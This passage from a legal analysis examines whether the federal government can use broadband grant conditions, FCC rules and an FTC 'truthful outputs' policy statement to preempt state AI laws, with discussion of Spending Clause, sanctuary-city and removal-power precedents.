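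A condition must also relate to the purpose of the grant. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Differences between states' drinking ages encouraged young people to drive across state borders to drink, so the condition served the highway program's goal of safe travel.

The link between AI laws and broadband is much looser. AI services use fast networks, so a state law that discouraged those services might slightly reduce demand for broadband. But Bullock finds it hard to imagine how a transparency rule for AI companies could significantly affect an internet provider's ability to build a network. Courts have rarely struck down a condition set by Congress for being unrelated to the funding, so the states would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

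Coercion is probably the weakest argument against withholding the money. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that Congress went too far by threatening to end all of a state's Medicaid funding unless the state expanded the program. That money made up more than 10 percent of an average state's budget, whereas South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget in *Dole*. Wisconsin's $300 million in BEAD money is a one-time sum equal to about half of one percent of the state's annual spending. On these figures, the BEAD threat is far closer to *Dole* than to *NFIB*, though Bullock calls it arguably coercive.

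If Congress enacted the AI condition itself, that would remove the objection about authority and, if the wording were clear, the one about notice. Courts might well uphold such a law. AI for Lawyers similarly contrasts the drinking-age law, in which Congress spelled out the terms, with an order by one man. According to Bullock, the final drafts of the 2025 moratorium put BEAD money at risk only for states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new funding, a milder condition than the order's.

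### The sanctuary-city cases

Courts have ruled on grant conditions set by the executive most often in disputes over "sanctuary" cities, which limit their help with federal immigration enforcement. In the 2018 San Francisco case, the Ninth Circuit held that the president could not pursue his own policy by withholding money that Congress had appropriated. The same year, the Seventh Circuit ruled for Chicago in a dispute over police grants. The Justice Department had required cities to give immigration agents access to jails and notice of prisoners' release dates, and the court found that Congress had not authorized those terms.

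The Second Circuit disagreed in *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020), upholding the same conditions because it read the grant statute as giving the Attorney General more discretion. The Supreme Court never resolved the conflict because the parties dropped their cases after President Joe Biden took office. The administration can therefore cite one appeals court that accepted conditions that the statute did not explicitly mention, though those conditions at least concerned law enforcement, as the grants did.

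The closest recent case began when Trump told agencies to keep federal funds from sanctuary jurisdictions. The Department of Transportation then made cooperation with immigration enforcement a condition of all its grant agreements. In November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled for the states that sued. As Bullock recounts, the court held that the department had exceeded its statutory power, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause. An appeals court could still disagree, but the reasoning fits the BEAD condition well, because AI transparency is as unrelated to laying cable as immigration enforcement is to paving roads.

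### Obstacles to a lawsuit over BEAD

A state with a good argument may still struggle to get a court to hear it. Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions, but section 1702(o) exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from that act. Section 1702(n) also requires courts to uphold a decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. The states in the Rhode Island case did not face either of these limits.

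States could try to avoid the special rules by arguing that NTIA acted so far outside the statute that the rules do not apply. Bullock calls this a narrow exception. The Supreme Court made it look even narrower in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), comparing such claims to a "Hail Mary pass". A constitutional claim has a better chance, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress says so plainly. States would therefore do best to present NTIA's lack of authority as a violation of Congress's power over spending.

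Even a state that expected to win might give in. Bullock points out that a delay of several years could be enough to discourage some states from passing AI laws.

### Other federal grants

Section 5(b) applies the same approach to discretionary grants, which agencies award by their own judgment instead of a fixed formula. Bullock notes that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and that more than a quarter of it is discretionary. The order tells agencies to determine whether they "may" attach an AI condition, but it sets no deadline and leaves the legal question to each agency.

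Unlike the BEAD provision, this part of section 5 lets agencies consider any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, even if the Commerce Department has not listed it. It is also more lenient, because a state can keep such a law if it agrees not to enforce it. It is unclear how much that would help companies, since governors generally cannot suspend statutes on their own and a promise by state officials would not necessarily stop private lawsuits.

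The legality of withholding money will vary by grant. An agency has a fair case if Congress gave it wide discretion over a program to promote AI, and a poor one if the program funds bridge construction. States can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. They would be wise to sue before an agency cancels a grant, because in two 2025 cases the Supreme Court indicated that claims over terminated grants generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. In the second case, the Court let a challenge to the underlying policy guidance continue in district court.

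### What NTIA did in 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee in February 2026 that states would get to keep and use the non-deployment money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. On March 6, five days before the order's deadline, NTIA postponed its guidance on how states could spend the money and which might be ineligible, saying it needed time to review many comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

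NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that the guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She wanted some of the money to go toward modernizing 911 call centers. Stateside said it was still unclear how the Commerce Department would enforce the AI condition.

The notice that NTIA issued on September 3 opened another construction round for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance". Roll Call's account of the notice mentions no AI condition. A day later, the agency said that more guidance on non-deployment funds was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

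On September 30, six senators led by Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and Republican Susan Collins objected to the wait in a letter urging Lutnick and Roth to issue the guidance, according to Keith (2026), *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. The sum available for other uses is still changing. In November NTIA sent states lists of locations for the new round, and state broadband offices have about three months to settle challenges to them, according to Neenan (2026), *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*. The new projects will use some of the money, but the satellite company Starlink is giving up $700 million in BEAD awards, which could add to the remainder, according to POTs and PANs (2026), *Starlink Walks Away from BEAD*.

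The delay has weakened the threat, because a state that repealed its AI law would still have had to wait for its money. Colorado's repeal of the law that Trump criticized is poor evidence that the funding threat worked. Governor Jared Polis had disliked the law long before the threat, and Bullock notes that he was willing to support broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

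## What the FCC and FTC were told to do

Sections 6 and 7 of the order rely on the FCC and the FTC. Unlike the Task Force, these agencies can issue regulations that displace state law. But Congress created the FTC in 1914 and the FCC in 1934 and has never told either to regulate AI development.

### Why agencies need power from Congress

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court applied to the FCC the rule that an agency can preempt state law only with power from Congress. The FCC had told states how quickly to write off the cost of telephone equipment when they set local phone rates. The Court sided with the states because the Communications Act left local service to them. It added that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers that power. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) has quoted this passage against the FTC.

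For forty years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves how far an agency's power extends. They may still give weight to the agency's reasoning, particularly if the agency has long held the same view.

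Another line of cases, including *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic and political importance. An agency would probably need such authorization to override the states' AI rules.

### The FCC's disclosure standard

According to Bullock, the state laws that an FCC disclosure standard would preempt probably include California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. The FCC can lawfully open a proceeding and ask whether it has the power to set such a standard, and legal problems would begin only if it adopted a binding one.

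The Communications Act gives the FCC its main powers over telecommunications, which the act defines as carrying information of a user's choice, unchanged, between points the user chooses. Unlike a phone call, a chatbot that composes an answer does not fit that definition. It is closer to what the act calls an information service, over which the FCC has much less power. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Loper Bright* and held that even broadband internet access is an information service. AI developers are further from the telephone network than broadband companies are.

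A lack of power to regulate also prevents the FCC from overriding state rules. In 2018 it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and it barred states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules, holding that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it has no authority to regulate. California later enforced its own net neutrality law.

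The FCC can sometimes regulate matters outside its explicit powers if it must do so to carry out a duty Congress gave it, but that route looks unpromising too. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the same appeals court struck down a rule that made television sets recognize an anti-copying signal, because the rule governed what the sets did after a broadcast had arrived. Most of an AI developer's work has even less to do with transmission. Goldsmith and Manning's completion power would not supply the missing authority, since Congress has enacted no AI disclosure scheme for the president to complete.

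Before the order, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr had suggested Section 253 of the Communications Act as another source of authority, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation on provisions concerning preemption* explains that the section bars state laws that prohibit companies from providing telecommunications services, and lets the FCC preempt them. In September 2025 the FCC asked whether state AI laws had that effect on wired networks. In a parallel inquiry into wireless networks, it invited the public to "provide legal theories" for preempting state AI laws, according to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025).

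Section 253 might reach a state law that stopped phone companies from using AI to run their networks, if the ban effectively kept them from offering service. It is hard to see how it could reach a law that makes a developer publish a safety plan. In December 2025, 23 state attorneys general told the FCC that their AI laws, on subjects such as rent-setting software and new kinds of consumer scams, were not "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reported that industry groups supported the inquiry.

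Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock cites, strongly supports preempting state AI laws but also doubts the FCC's power to do so. He found it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed and called the effort "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, largely agreed. Even if the FCC did find the power, AI companies could raise the same First Amendment objection to a federal disclosure duty that Trump raises to state ones.

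The day after Trump signed the order, Carr promised a proceeding, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025). He then told a senator that the agency was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. But the FCC's deadline depended on the Commerce Department's list, which was late. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the main federal attempts at preemption mentioned no FCC standard.

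### The FTC's "truthful outputs" theory

The FTC released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on July 1, 2026, almost four months after its March 11 deadline, with comments due by July 31. The vote was 2–0, and no Democrat took part because Trump had fired both Democratic commissioners in 2025. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal.

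Section 7 of the order relies on an argument with four steps:

1. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices.
2. A state law makes a developer alter an AI model's truthful outputs.
3. The altered outputs deceive consumers.
4. The state law therefore conflicts with the FTC Act, which preempts it.

The FTC clearly has the power to act against deception. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects a decision to buy or use a product. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), the commission has already brought cases against companies over misleading claims about how well their AI products work.

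The other steps are easier to test with an example. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants, and a state requires it to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Colorado's original AI Act did. The company discovers that the software scores women lower than equally qualified men and corrects the scores.

The company may not have altered a truthful output. A score predicts how well someone will do a job, and if the software underrated women, the correction made its predictions more accurate. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, gives the similar example of facial recognition systems, which developers have to fine-tune to work equally well on black and white faces.

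The FTC's argument is stronger when accuracy and equal results conflict. A lender's model might predict defaults slightly less accurately if its developer removed zip codes that also track race. But the state law may not require removing them. Bullock found nothing in Colorado's original act that ordered untruthful outputs. The act banned only unlawful discrimination, so in his view it could require a false output only if some other valid law already did.

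The FTC relies on indirect pressure instead. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency appears concerned that a developer that might be liable for its customers' discrimination could alter its model's outputs to protect itself. Colorado replaced the act on May 14, 2026, with a law based mainly on notices, but the FTC still uses the state as its central example because it believes the new law could also make developers liable for their customers' actions.

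It is also hard to show that the corrected scores deceive anyone. The FTC argues that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, the most accurate output they can achieve, so users do not expect hidden aims. It does not consider hallucinations, false statements caused by models' technical limits, deceptive in themselves. Its theory therefore concerns hidden purposes more than false outputs, although Trump's order refers to truth.

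An employer who buys hiring software presumably expects it to comply with discrimination law. In comments on the proposal, the Massachusetts attorney general and 20 others cited a federal settlement with iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 over software that automatically rejected older job applicants. If removing unlawful bias were deceptive, federal employment law would also require deception.

The commission also accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by being honest about its model's aims, according to a summary of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Arnold & Porter warns that a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough, but the company in the example could state beside each score that it had adjusted the results to comply with discrimination law. Colorado's original act did not forbid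 such a notice and required several others.

That concession badly weakens the claim of preemption. The FTC admits that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* adds that the act does not occupy the field either, since every state has its own consumer protection law. That leaves only conflict preemption, and a company can obey both laws by adjusting its scores and disclosing that it does so. A state law would create a conflict if it required the adjustment and banned the disclosure, but Colorado's did not.

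The FTC could instead argue that such state laws are an obstacle to the purpose of the federal act. In Arnold & Porter's account of the argument, state liability encourages developers to make adjustments they would struggle to disclose fully or apply consistently. This version of the theory is more promising, but it has no clear limit, because almost any state rule on product design gives companies something they might fail to disclose.

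Precedent does not help the FTC much either. Bullock found no earlier case of the agency using the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the FTC came close to the opposite view, publishing guidance that selling or using racially biased algorithms could itself be unfair or deceptive.

In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an FTC rule that declared certain state restrictions on optometrists unfair. It held that Congress had not clearly given the commission power over states acting as lawmakers. The FTC could reply that its AI statement is aimed at companies, so any conflict with state law comes from the FTC Act itself, but it would still have to prove that the conflict exists.

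### What a policy statement can do

Agencies can usually issue a policy statement without asking for comments, because it does not bind the public. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance and calls the FTC's request for comments a "curious step". To make a binding rule on deceptive practices, the FTC would generally have to follow a slower procedure, which includes offering an informal hearing and finding that the practice is widespread.

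The Supreme Court considered a similar announcement in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and won a lawsuit in Vermont over the drug's warning label. The manufacturer relied on a statement by the Food and Drug Administration that federal approval of a label preempted such lawsuits. The Court gave that statement no weight, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position and had not let the states comment on the new one.

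The FTC has avoided one of those mistakes by inviting comments. But its theory is new, and Trump ordered the conclusion before the commission studied the question, so a judge has little reason to defer to it. Twenty-one attorneys general told the FTC that only Congress or the courts can declare state law preempted. EPIC (2026) said it was false to suggest that companies could violate the FTC Act by complying with state AI laws.

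The statement could still change how companies behave. The FTC says that trying to comply with state law does not excuse deception, so it could investigate a developer that adjusted its model to satisfy a state without disclosing it. Arnold & Porter expects the risk to extend to businesses that customize someone else's model. A cautious company might disclose its adjustments, or make fewer of them and risk a dispute with the state.

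Companies could also challenge such an investigation under the First Amendment. They might argue that decisions about a model's answers are editorial judgments, and that terms like "objectivity" are too vague to enforce. The FTC would probably reply that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. That argument works for a false advertisement about a model but is less convincing for a model's answer to a political question.

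States would struggle to challenge a proposal that binds nobody. A court is more likely to rule on the FTC's theory if the agency sues a developer, or if a developer uses the theory as a defense against a state. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still listed a possible ruling on the theory among the developments to watch.

### Whether the president can direct the commissions

Congress designed both commissions to have some independence from the White House. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove an FTC commissioner only for specified causes, such as neglect of duty. The ruling was still in force when Trump signed the order in December 2025. In another order that February, he had told independent agencies to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the Attorney General.

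The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case over Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner. The Court held 6–3 that the limits on removing FTC commissioners are unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. Trump already had firmer control over the FCC because the Communications Act never expressly limited the president's power to remove FCC commissioners.

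The FTC released its proposal two days after the decision, but there is little sign that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, needed the threat of dismissal to act. He said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of expanding American dominance in AI, according to the FTC. Lawyers still disagree about whether a president may personally make a decision that Congress assigned to an agency, or may only fire officials who decide against his wishes. The distinction matters little for sections 6 and 7, since both chairmen agreed to act.

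*Slaughter* gives the president more control over the commissions' existing powers without adding to them. Trump can dismiss a commissioner who votes against the final FTC statement, but a judge would still have to find a conflict between the state law and the FTC Act.
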